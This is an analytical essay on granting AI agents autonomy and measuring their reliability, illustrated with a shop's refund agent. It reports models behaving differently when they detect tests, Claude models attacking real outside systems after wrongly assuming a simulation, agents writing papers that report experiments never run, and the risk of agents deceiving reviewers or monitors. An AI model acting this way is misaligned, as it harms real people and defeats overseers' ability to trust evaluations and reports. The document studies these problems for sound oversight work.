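In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in comparable situations in real use. The test measured whether agents respect warnings they meet in the middle of a task. All six models did worse in the test, although one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is watching. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the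 gap was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. In some attempts, the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 61.3% of those attempts succeeded. In others, it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, and only 22.8% succeeded, presumably because a model that mistakes a warning for an attack will ignore it. These are correlations, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. They found that telling the agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling it the correct or incorrect purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

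The same thing could happen when a shop tests an agent that handles refunds. Suppose a test order carries the note "Do not refund: customer has already disputed this charge with her bank." The agent might think the note was planted to trick it and pay the refund, even though it would obey the same note on a real order. The shop would then reject an agent that works well on real orders.

The study matched test cases to real ones only approximately and covered only six models, all from one company. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so a shop can still use the test to compare models. But the success-based condition requires the actual success rate to be above a threshold, and a ranking can be right even if every rate in it is off by 20 points.

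Making tests more realistic helps only for a while. OpenAI says that an environment that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, because stronger models are better at spotting odd tool responses and invented data. Models can recognize even a replay of a real conversation as a test if the simulated tools respond inconsistently.

Models also sometimes mistake real use for a test. Infobae reports that in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases in the Codex records, the six models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated. An agent may therefore treat a real customer as fictional.

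The people who run a test can wrongly believe it is isolated from real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

In a separate UK test, AISI deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it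 said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If the refund agent pays a thief in a test and notes that the thief is probably fictional, the shop should still count the run as a failure.

### Measuring after release

No test settles these questions in advance, so the shop has to keep measuring once the agent is used with real customers. The shop can start measuring before it lets the agent take any action.

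In shadow running, the agent receives real requests and records what it would do, while an employee makes the decision that counts. Because the requests are real, the mix of orders and the customers' spelling match real use. Disagreements need interpreting because the employee is sometimes wrong. If each request has one right answer, the two disagree on 3% of requests, and the employee is wrong on 1%, then the agent is wrong on between 2% and 4%.

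Shadow running can't show everything an agent would do in real use. If the agent would have asked the customer for a photo but the employee didn't, the customer never sends one, and nobody learns what the agent would have done with it. The payment tool also has to return a fake confirmation, which might reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

The shop then begins a staged rollout, in which it lets the agent act within narrow limits and widens them as results come in. Utah's regulators used similar phases for an AI system that renews prescriptions. The shop might begin with refunds of up to $25. If the agent failed 5% of the time, 300 refunds would include about 15 failures, so the shop could discover the problem while losing at most $375 in wrong payments.

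Success at one stage is not direct evidence about the next, because larger refunds may involve more items, more cards and more determined fraud. During the first stage, the shop can have the agent propose larger refunds for an employee to approve. The shop will then have a record of how the agent handles refunds between $25 and $50 before it considers raising the limit to $50.

Once the agent pays refunds on its own, an employee can check a random sample of them afterwards. At 200 refunds a day and $2 a review, checking one in ten costs $40 a day instead of $400. The sample has to be random because relying on complaints would probably miss errors in the customer's favor, such as a $65 refund for a $40 kettle.

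Complaints also don't show how often agents fail, though they help to identify causes. Pan and colleagues mention Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. They decline to calculate failure rates from such incidents because nobody has published how many conversations went well.

Sampling detects a sudden jump in the failure rate much faster than a slow rise. If the rate jumps to 5%, a daily sample of 20 refunds has a 64% chance of including at least one failure on the first day. If it rises gradually from 0.5% to 1%, the employee will see a failure about every five days instead of every ten, and it could take months to be confident that anything has changed.

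Pan and colleagues want the organisation to record every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. Deciding what a change affects takes judgement. A new tool for store credit mainly affects cases where the agent must choose between credit and cash. A new model could affect anything, so the shop has little choice but to repeat the whole test. Agents that save lessons from their own work are even harder to retest, because they change without anyone releasing a new version. Pan and colleagues would treat every saved change as a repair to the system, with its own version number and a fresh check.

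The shop should decide in advance what result will end the agent's permission to issue refunds without approval, for the same reason it sets the success threshold before choosing an agent. Suppose employees must approve refunds again whenever three or more in a sample of 100 are wrong. An agent whose failure rate is still 0.5% has a 1.4% chance of triggering the rule in any one sample, while an agent that has deteriorated to 5% has an 88% chance. With a new sample of 100 every five days, the good agent will probably trigger the rule at least once in a year. After a false alarm, employees would approve refunds for a few days while someone investigates, which most shops could tolerate.

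The shop doesn't have to wait for failures if it can see that conditions have changed. Engineers who build self-driving cars define an "operational design domain", the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 21448, an automotive safety standard that emphasises defining this domain, detecting when the system has left it and falling back to something safe. The shop could send a case straight from the refund agent to an employee when a message is in Portuguese or an order has no delivery record.

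### Assurance-conditioned authorization

Mehdi Shajari's *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (November 2026) turns these practices into a mechanism that software could run continuously. Its central idea is that evidence can remain valid but stop applying. If the shop tested its agent in March and the payment service changed its date format in May, the March results still accurately record what happened, but they describe a system the shop no longer has.

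A piece of evidence *e* therefore counts at time *t* only if two conditions hold:

Valid(*e*, *t*) ∧ Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

*X*ₜ stands for the current state of everything relevant, including the model, instructions, tools and surroundings. Applied to the shop, the mechanism works as follows:

1. The shop sets a ceiling that no evidence can raise, such as refunds of up to $100.
2. It stores each test result with the conditions under which the result holds, for instance a particular model and payment service.
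3. The results that are both valid and applicable support specific claims, such as "the agent pays the right amount on single-card orders".
4. The shop's policy converts those claims into permissions. Two shops with identical evidence may reasonably set different limits.
5. When something changes, the software finds the claims that depended on it and works out the permissions again.

When the payment service changes, the agent might keep its permission to look up orders and draft replies but need approval for every payment. This restriction is justified because the evidence for letting it pay without approval no longer covers the current system, even if nobody has shown that the agent has become worse. A change that affects none of the evidence, such as a new logo in the chat window, doesn't change the permissions. Permissions can also expand again, up to the ceiling, when new tests support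 them.

Shajari describes three responses, which an organisation can combine, when an agent has changed by learning. The organisation can restrict the agent to sandboxed or approved work until new test results are in. It can keep only the permissions that the existing evidence still supports. Or it can leave the permissions in place if the original tests explicitly covered that kind of change. Odd behaviour can also count as evidence, but a single anomaly need not lead to a restriction, since the agent may have changed its decision for a good reason.

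Ordinary access controls can miss a change in an agent's authority between the time an action is authorised and the time it is carried out. Suppose the agent has authority to pay an $80 refund, and the payment waits in a queue overnight. At midnight the payment service changes and the agent's authority shrinks. A payment tool that checks only whether someone authorised the refund will still send the money in the morning. Shajari's system numbers each state of the agent's authority and stamps that number, called an epoch, on every authorised action. If the refund carries epoch 7 and the current epoch is 8, the tool rejects it, and the refund needs a new decision under the new rules.

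Shajari has tested the mechanism only in a prototype for financial trading, with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker. The software denied actions nobody had permitted, reduced and restored an agent's authority as the evidence changed, and stopped out-of-date orders before they reached the broker. These tests show that the logic can run as designed, but they did not cover customer service or any other field, and Shajari does not claim that they show a reduction in harm.

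The mechanism also works only if someone or something detects the change. If the payment service changes its date format without notice, the epoch stays at 7, the March results still appear to apply, and the agent keeps paying refunds on its own until the failures show up in the employee's daily sample.

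## What should happen when success cannot be measured?

The shop's daily sample works because an employee can look at a finished refund and tell whether it was right. For much of the work people would like to give agents, nobody can judge the result this way, or not soon enough or often enough. The success-based condition never lets an agent do such work without prior approval, however capable the agent becomes. This is the main reason to think the condition is too strict. How serious the objection is depends on why success can't be measured, because each cause leaves different options.

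### Four causes

Suppose the shop has an agent choose which kettles to stock, and sells them all with a five-year guarantee. A kettle that still boils after five years is a clear success, but by the time the shop can check, it will have replaced the agent's model many times. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder real case, in which an agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. Feedback on its work comes only through financial losses or delays for patients.

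Scientific papers are hard to grade reliably. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had scientists at US national laboratories propose unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and GPT-6 Astra judged them. According to Inc. Russia, the scientists agreed with the judge about the direction of the research every time, but about scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases. Some of that disagreement may be due to errors by the model, but people disagree too, as METR's software maintainers did over patches that their projects had already accepted.

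Other tasks happen only once. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports on an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded after one avoidable intervention by a person, which it needed because it had forgotten where it stored some credentials. The result was quick and easy to check, but by the sample-size formula, one success in one run supports a claimed success rate of only 5%. Researchers could repeat the test with other apps, but a shop that moves its entire order history to a new database will probably do so once in a decade and has no comparable runs to count.

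The last reason success cannot be measured is that some harms are too rare to count. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found a group about moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around laboratories. Some of these calls may have been simulations. In a real laboratory, it is easy to check whether a container arrived safely. Showing that fires happen less than once in a million moves would take three million moves without a fire, which is too many to run.

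### Splitting the task

The shop could split the task of choosing kettles into parts, as it did with the market report, and have a program check prices, safety certificates and guarantee terms, but durability would remain unchecked. In the sodium example, splitting means estimating the chance of each mistake and multiplying those chances together, which is valid only if the mistakes are independent.

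Splitting helps more with research. Xuan (2026), in *REE*, turned 100 open research problems into tasks with a numerical score. An agent has up to 12 hours to improve a working starter solution, and the benchmark compares the result with an established expert solution. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. In Welleck's test, agents had to write the whole paper, and none of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions.

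These results are not directly comparable, because one standard was beating a single existing solution and the other was meeting every condition on a list. But 114 of the 135 papers also failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. People can recognize that a paper reports an experiment that never ran without agreeing on what makes a paper good. Splitting can therefore show that an agent has failed at a task even when nobody could show that it had succeeded, which is enough to refuse permission but not to grant it.

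Of the 21 papers that passed the integrity check, GPT-6 Astra wrote 11, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four, according to Inc. Russia. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which is a reason for some caution about its lead.

### Measuring a proxy

A proxy is something the shop can measure now that should correlate with what it cares about. A machine could boil a kettle 5,000 times in about a month, roughly as many times as a household does in five years. This test would miss slow rust, but it is a sensible proxy because repeated heating is one reason kettles break. Star ratings from the first week would be a bad proxy because a kettle can be pleasant to use and still be fragile.

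In customer service, handling time can improve while customers' problems go unsolved. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that retail agents cut handling time by 70–80% in early tests. It also cites evidence that repeat contacts, abandoned shopping carts and customers' willingness to recommend the company routinely worsen by 15–40%. The two sets of figures come from different sources, so they don't prove that both things happened in the same companies. But they could happen together. For example, an agent that ends a chat without refunding a cracked kettle shortens its handling time, and the customer writes again the next day. A shop that granted autonomy based on handling time would give more of it to agents that end chats this way.

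The shop could also count repeat contacts about the same order, but it would still need to check from time to time that its proxies track what customers experience. Such checks are uncommon in research. Meimandi and colleagues reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents and found that only 5% measured anything over time.

A simulation is another kind of proxy, and it can produce years of results quickly. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs an invented software company for 500 simulated days. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising and funds research, and must infer customers' satisfaction from cancellations and complaints. The score is the cash left at the end. Most models went bankrupt, and a simple set of rules with no AI did better than nearly all of them.

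That is a good reason not to let those models run a company. A high score would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have learned what pleases simulated customers rather than real ones.

### Asking a panel of experts

If experts disagree because each sometimes makes mistakes, consulting more experts helps. If each expert is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three will be right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84%.

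If people disagree about whether a task succeeded because they want different things, a vote only shows which preference is more common. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of designing "a compelling logo", where success is largely a matter of taste and a person has to say what they value. A design shop could decide that a logo succeeds if four of its five designers would use it, but success would then be measurable only because the shop had chosen that definition.

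*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) uses experts who know the question unusually well. In its "shadow evaluation", an agent tackles the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the result. The researchers did this with two unpublished papers, giving the agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions, and the graders clearly rejected both of the agents' papers.

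*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, acknowledges that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The researchers also spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, which add evidence that doesn't depend on the graders' taste. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and stopped with more than half of their budget for AI model use unspent.

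A panel can improve the grading, but the sample is still small. Evidence for a 99% success rate would take 299 such papers without a rejection. The app has the same problem, because the logs and a record of every intervention help explain one run but are little help in predicting the next.

### Keeping approval, or allowing only what can be undone

Prior approval suits the database move because it has few steps, and a person who understands the old system can check each one before the agent carries it out. Approval helps less with the kettle order, because the employee who signs it can't know whether the kettles will last five years either. The employee might still catch an absurd choice, and the shop would know who was responsible.

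Limiting the agent to actions that can be undone works for every example except the sodium, because nobody can undo a fire. The shop can order 50 kettles on sale or return instead of buying 5,000 outright. It can keep the old database running for a month after the move. A research agent can write any number of drafts if a person decides what to publish.

However, somebody has to notice a mistake while it can still be undone. If the supplier accepts returns for 60 days and the kettles start failing in their third year, the fault appears too late to return them. Reversible actions therefore still require measurement, but it is easier to measure whether someone will spot a failure in time than how often the agent succeeds.

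### Permission by stakes and reversibility

There is a good case for setting an agent's permissions by how much damage it could do rather than by how often it succeeds. Shops trust employees to choose window displays, answer awkward emails and train new colleagues, but rarely measure how well they do it. Instead, shops control the risk by limiting what each employee can spend or sign. The worst possible loss is also often easier to know than the success rate. If the payment tool limits an agent to $500 a month, the shop knows without any testing that the agent can't spend more than that.

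Refusing harmless work also has a cost. If the shop has 10,000 products and reviewing a description costs $2, reviewing every description an agent writes would cost $20,000 and mostly catch clumsy phrases that someone could fix later in a minute.

The earlier cost comparison supports this argument. It favoured skipping review when the failure rate was below *c* / (*dL*), where *c* is the cost of a review, *d* the share of failures the reviewer catches and *L* the loss from a failure. No failure rate can exceed 100%, so when *c* / (*dL*) is greater than 1, the condition holds for every agent, however bad. This happens when

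*L* < *c* / *d*

If a review costs $2 and catches 80% of failures, the limit is $2.50. When a mistake costs less than that, as with the $2 loyalty voucher, the shop can skip the review without knowing the agent's success rate. The formula doesn't show whether handing out vouchers is worthwhile, so the shop would still want a monthly cap on them.

Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as one of the basic characteristics of a task. Drafting an email is reversible, while sending one, deleting a database or making a financial trade is not. They would give agents standing permission for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. If a reversible part of a task fails, the system can assign it again, but if an irreversible, critical part fails, the system should stop the work or bring in a person.

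The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies, recommends starting with work where errors are minor and reversible. It also advises each company to set stricter limits on irreversible actions and to keep a register of consequential actions, recording why each one matters, whether it can be reversed, what check it needs and who approves it.

Arora and colleagues sort actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. Their hospital discharge agents may read a patient's chart on their own and propose draft instructions to a clinician, but may never sign the discharge order. This lets an agent do part of a high-stakes job without being able to cause the worst damage.

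None of these three proposals fully replaces measuring success. The Forum also wants early uses to have clear performance standards, and it requires evidence from evaluations before a company expands an agent's authority. Tomašev and colleagues make standing permission depend on something verifiable, such as a safety certificate, a good reputation or membership of an organisation. Arora and colleagues rule out agents when nobody can verify the outcome, and also when the agent's actions would be irreversible or high-stakes.

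This is partly because the pure version relies on someone's estimate of the stakes, which can be as wrong as an estimate of the success rate. For example, a product description may seem harmless but wrongly tell customers that a kettle is safe to leave boiling unattended. The agent might repeat that sentence across 300 products before anyone reads it, and *L* has to include every copy and any harm to customers.

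If the shop can cap the total loss from the agent's errors below the cost of reviews, requiring measured success is too strict, and the shop should be free to let the agent act without measurement. This exception covers vouchers and most product descriptions, but not sodium content.

### Liability and insurance

Another possibility is to let agents act and hold someone liable when the agents fail. This already happens to some extent. Meimandi and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal's decision to hold Air Canada liable for its chatbot's mistake about fares. A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to test the agent, or to keep it away from jobs it does badly, even if no regulator sets a required success rate.

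Tomašev and colleagues propose a more formal version. The agent's side posts a bond before starting a job. The job counts as successful unless the client posts a matching bond and challenges it within a set period. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. For long chains in which agents hire other agents, the researchers suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person in charge for fresh authority.

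Liability suits the kettles well because the manufacturer's guarantee already puts the risk on the party that knows most about how they were made. But liability works only if someone eventually finds the failure and can prove it, so no bond is large enough if nobody can ever tell a good result from a bad one. Suppose an operator saves $10 a job by skipping checks, and only one such job in 100 leads to a successful challenge. The bond must then exceed $1,000 to make skipping the checks unprofitable.

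Insurers have a similar problem when setting prices. A premium has to cover at least the failure rate multiplied by the average loss per failure, but the failure rate is unknown. An insurer could guess, charge extra for the uncertainty, run its own tests or refuse cover.

An insurer could, though, learn things about rare harms that no single shop can. A shop that makes 200 refunds a day makes 73,000 a year, and would expect a one-in-a-million failure about once in 14 years. An insurer with 1,000 such shops would expect about 73 claims a year. But many of those shops may use the same model. The World Economic Forum warns that a single flaw in a shared model could spread through all of a company's agents at once. An insurer would face the same danger across all its customers, and hundreds of claims could arrive in one week after years of calm.

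Liability and insurance can do little about harm that money can't repair. A payment after a laboratory fire can replace the building but not a researcher's eyesight. The harm may also exceed what the operator can pay. A company with $1 million in assets that causes $50 million of damage will compensate at most 2% of it unless it has insurance, so the threat of liability gives it far too little reason to be careful. When a task could cause either kind of harm, someone has to prevent the harm.

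### What organisations do now

The production study by Pan and colleagues is the most detailed survey of how companies handle these problems. Between April and November 2025, the researchers surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Their main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were in use or in a pilot.

| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
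| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| An AI judge checks the output | 52% | The same 31 answers |
| Team evaluates the agent without a benchmark | 75% | 20 interviews |
| Agent follows a largely fixed workflow | 80% | 20 interviews |

Most of these teams, then, have not measured success as the success-based condition requires, and rely on the other responses instead. One team's agent investigates faults in live software but can only read the system and write reports for engineers. Other teams keep an agent in a sandbox until its changes pass a set of checks. Just over half of the deployed agents serve the company's own employees, who can spot mistakes before they reach a customer.

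The figures are rough because many respondents skipped questions, and respondents came largely from events and professional networks close to the researchers. Agents have also improved a great deal since 2025.

Anthropic's February 2026 study uses records of agents' actions rather than people's reports. Of 998,481 tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified each call in isolation, so it may have missed a safeguard elsewhere in a customer's system or a harmful sequence of individually harmless calls.

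The same study shows how people extend autonomy without a formal rule. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to rely less on approving actions in advance and more on being ready to step in, based on their own impression of how well the agent works. This loosely resembles the success-based condition, but nobody sets a threshold or counts the failures.

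### How much useful work would the rule forbid?

Agents do much of their current work in fields where success is comparatively easy to check. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and Pan and colleagues found that programming was unusual in having fast automatic checks. Companies may already be choosing work they can measure, which would make the rule seem less burdensome than it is. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that many other jobs have unclear goals that change along the way. People may also disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well.

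*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If that is right, requiring measured success before granting autonomy forbids little that would be useful today. For example, an agent that writes papers about experiments that were never run shouldn't publish unsupervised, with or without this requirement.

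The evidence for a chasm is suggestive but limited. The shadow evaluations covered two papers, and Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run them. Results are also improving quickly on work that people judge as a whole, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If agents become good at open-ended work before anyone finds a cheap way to grade it, the rule will start to deny permission to agents that are good enough to have it, and nobody will be able to identify them.

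Even then, it would forbid only acting without approval. A person who spends a day reading a paper that took an agent six days loses little by having to approve it. The burden is greatest when an agent takes thousands of small actions and a person has to read each one, as with the product descriptions. In many of those cases the possible loss is also small, so the exception for low stakes removes much of the work. The burden remains for tasks that are frequent, consequential and hard to judge, such as deciding which patients' insurance claims to dispute.

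Kapoor and colleagues also warn against preserving existing arrangements for their own sake, and cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. That example supports measuring more than it supports waiving measurement, because claims about the cars' safety rest on records of how they drive. Their discussion of medicine is more relevant here. Clinical trials take years, and they argue that people who recognise this delay should go on to ask whether drugs could be tested faster. A company could likewise look for ways to measure its unmeasurable tasks. It could pay for the boiling machine, or follow up a sample of disputed insurance claims to see how the patients fared, and move each task into the measurable group when the evidence allowed.

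## Should some actions need a person however well the agent scores?

The success-based condition may also be too lax, because once an agent scores high enough, the condition no longer forbids it from doing anything. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that certain agents should stay off limits whatever they score. The researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models.

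### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues rank agents by how much control the model has over what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model picks between branches, chooses tools and their inputs, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They define full autonomy as the ability to do this "beyond predefined constraints".

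Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each level gives the system some control that a user or developer used to have.
2. Across 14 values, the effects of giving up control differ. More autonomy brings both benefits and risks for efficiency, for example, but mostly risks for safety, security and privacy.
3. Below the highest level, developers choose what code the agent can call, so they can block dangerous actions in advance. An agent that writes its own code can get around limits in ways they did not foresee.
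4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against this, and systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.
5. Developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents.

This conclusion rules out less than the title suggests. A refund agent that pays every customer without approval is not fully autonomous in this sense, because the shop wrote the payment tool and decided what it can do. Coding agents are harder to classify because the paper's table of levels counts any model that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, while the paper's definition covers only code that goes beyond set limits. A coding agent confined to a sandbox therefore meets the table's description but not the definition.

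The argument is much stronger for the narrower group. If an agent can rewrite its own limits, its tools and operating conditions may change during a run, and earlier measurements don't cover what it does next. The success-based condition wouldn't let such an agent act alone either.

The evidence for the second step is thin. Mitchell and colleagues drew on research, industry surveys, product marketing and news articles, which can show how autonomy might cause harm but not how often it does. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Those people were responding to a rare alarm, had an obvious reason to take care and could check a second source of evidence, whereas an employee approving the 400th request of the day may have none of these advantages.

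### What better measurement could fix

The worry about giving up control also applies to ordinary agents, for three reasons that call for different remedies.

**Harm outside the task.** A success rate reflects only what the grader checks. When Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned but found that they never stopped trying to solve the exercises. A grader that checked only for a solution could have passed those runs. The refund agent might similarly post a customer's address on a courier's public forum to trace a parcel.

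The shop can remove much of this problem by adding a privacy rule and scoring the runs again, but the new score will still miss harms that nobody thought to look for. A person reading the agent's request for approval might notice such a harm, but only if the request reveals it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 incident reports, attributes 31 of them partly to uninformative approval prompts. For example, a user who approves a command to run a script also approves whatever is inside the script.

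Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent with good reliability scores might do its job well for now while pursuing aims its users do not share. Their study does not cover value alignment or deliberate attacks, and it uses "safety" only to mean how severe an agent's operational failures are. They also warn that developers could raise the scores without fixing the underlying faults, so they want human oversight, sandboxed testing and incident monitoring as well as good scores.

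Suppose an agent pays refunds below $100 correctly but would send larger ones to a thief. Testing it on large refunds would help expose this, unless the agent could recognise the test and behave well only then. So measurement can reduce the risk of missing such behaviour, but cannot eliminate it while models can tell tests from real use.

Requiring approval may not work either, because an agent that meant to deceive its reviewer would make the harmful request look routine. Fixed limits, such as the payment tool's card check, protect better here because they would stop the theft even if nobody noticed anything odd.

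Even a perfect score doesn't make anyone answerable for what an agent does. Feng and colleagues recommend their lowest level of autonomy for high-stakes expert work, partly because leaving the user out can cause accountability problems. If an agent wrongly accuses a customer of fraud, the customer needs a person who can explain the decision, reverse it and accept the consequences.

That person need not have approved the accusation beforehand. The shop's owner can answer for putting the agent to work, as Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot, and for refunds this is probably enough. It is less convincing for a decision to end a patient's treatment. Even if an unattended system made fewer mistakes than doctors, someone could reasonably object that a person ought to have weighed the case, and better measurement would not resolve that objection. Requiring a person's approval would meet it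 only if that person really weighs the case, which someone clicking "approve" may not do.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI-suggested labels when correcting them took extra effort. Approval prompts also make accepting easier than refusing, since accepting takes one click and refusing means working out what should happen instead.

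*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch an agent's mistakes. In the study, 36 people who knew Python each used a coding agent to do six short programming tasks. On two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. In one of the two, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds.

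Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. They checked the code beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, but examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant. Of the people who missed a defect, 79% rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. One participant understood the expected output but not all of the code, and accepted the code after running the tests. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that such a person can remain formally responsible without understanding the work well enough to exercise that responsibility. The researchers planted the defects and chose how hard they were to find, so the 39% is not a general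 catch rate. The rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%.

A much larger experiment produced a lower figure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who worked with its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier instead of a person checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

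Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose. They might have been more careful with their employer's database. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

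Auto mode is itself a check, so neither comparison supports leaving an agent unchecked. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, points out that auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Reviewers' habits also seem to change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code for open-source projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues cannot rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify approving more of it.

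Giving reviewers more to read may not help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each of 12 people working with an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people and agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong, even though the agent displayed its steps. One participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart when the cart contained two. The researchers then designed a clearer display, which helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. People who missed errors were more confident with the new display.

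Reviewers may do better if they form their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy and the general public made an identification, then saw an AI recommendation. They switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. But the shop would then need an employee to work out every refund from scratch, which would remove most of the reason to use an agent.

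### Four hundred requests a day

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering too many prompts. Suppose the shop's agent handles 200 refunds a day and asks for approval twice on each, once to pay the customer and once to change the order record. If 1% of the 400 requests are wrong, the employee sees four bad requests a day among 396 good ones. At ten seconds per request, the employee spends about 67 minutes a day reviewing them.

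Suppose also that the employee catches errors at the rates in Anthropic's experiment, 17% in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. The expected number of catches is

(0.5 × 17%) + (3.5 × 5%) ≈ 0.26 a day

The employee stops about one bad request every four days and lets roughly 15 through in that time. Approving everything without looking would be right 99% of the time, so the employee learns that checking is pointless. A better agent makes this worse, because the employee sees bad requests less often.

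If the employee spent the same 67 minutes on only 40 requests, each would get 100 seconds. Suppose the shop could pick 40 that contained half of the errors, such as large refunds and orders paid with two cards, and the slower review caught 80% of those errors. The employee would then stop 1.6 bad requests a day. Reviewing a random 40 would stop 0.32, still slightly more than skimming all 400. The 80% is an assumption, but Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

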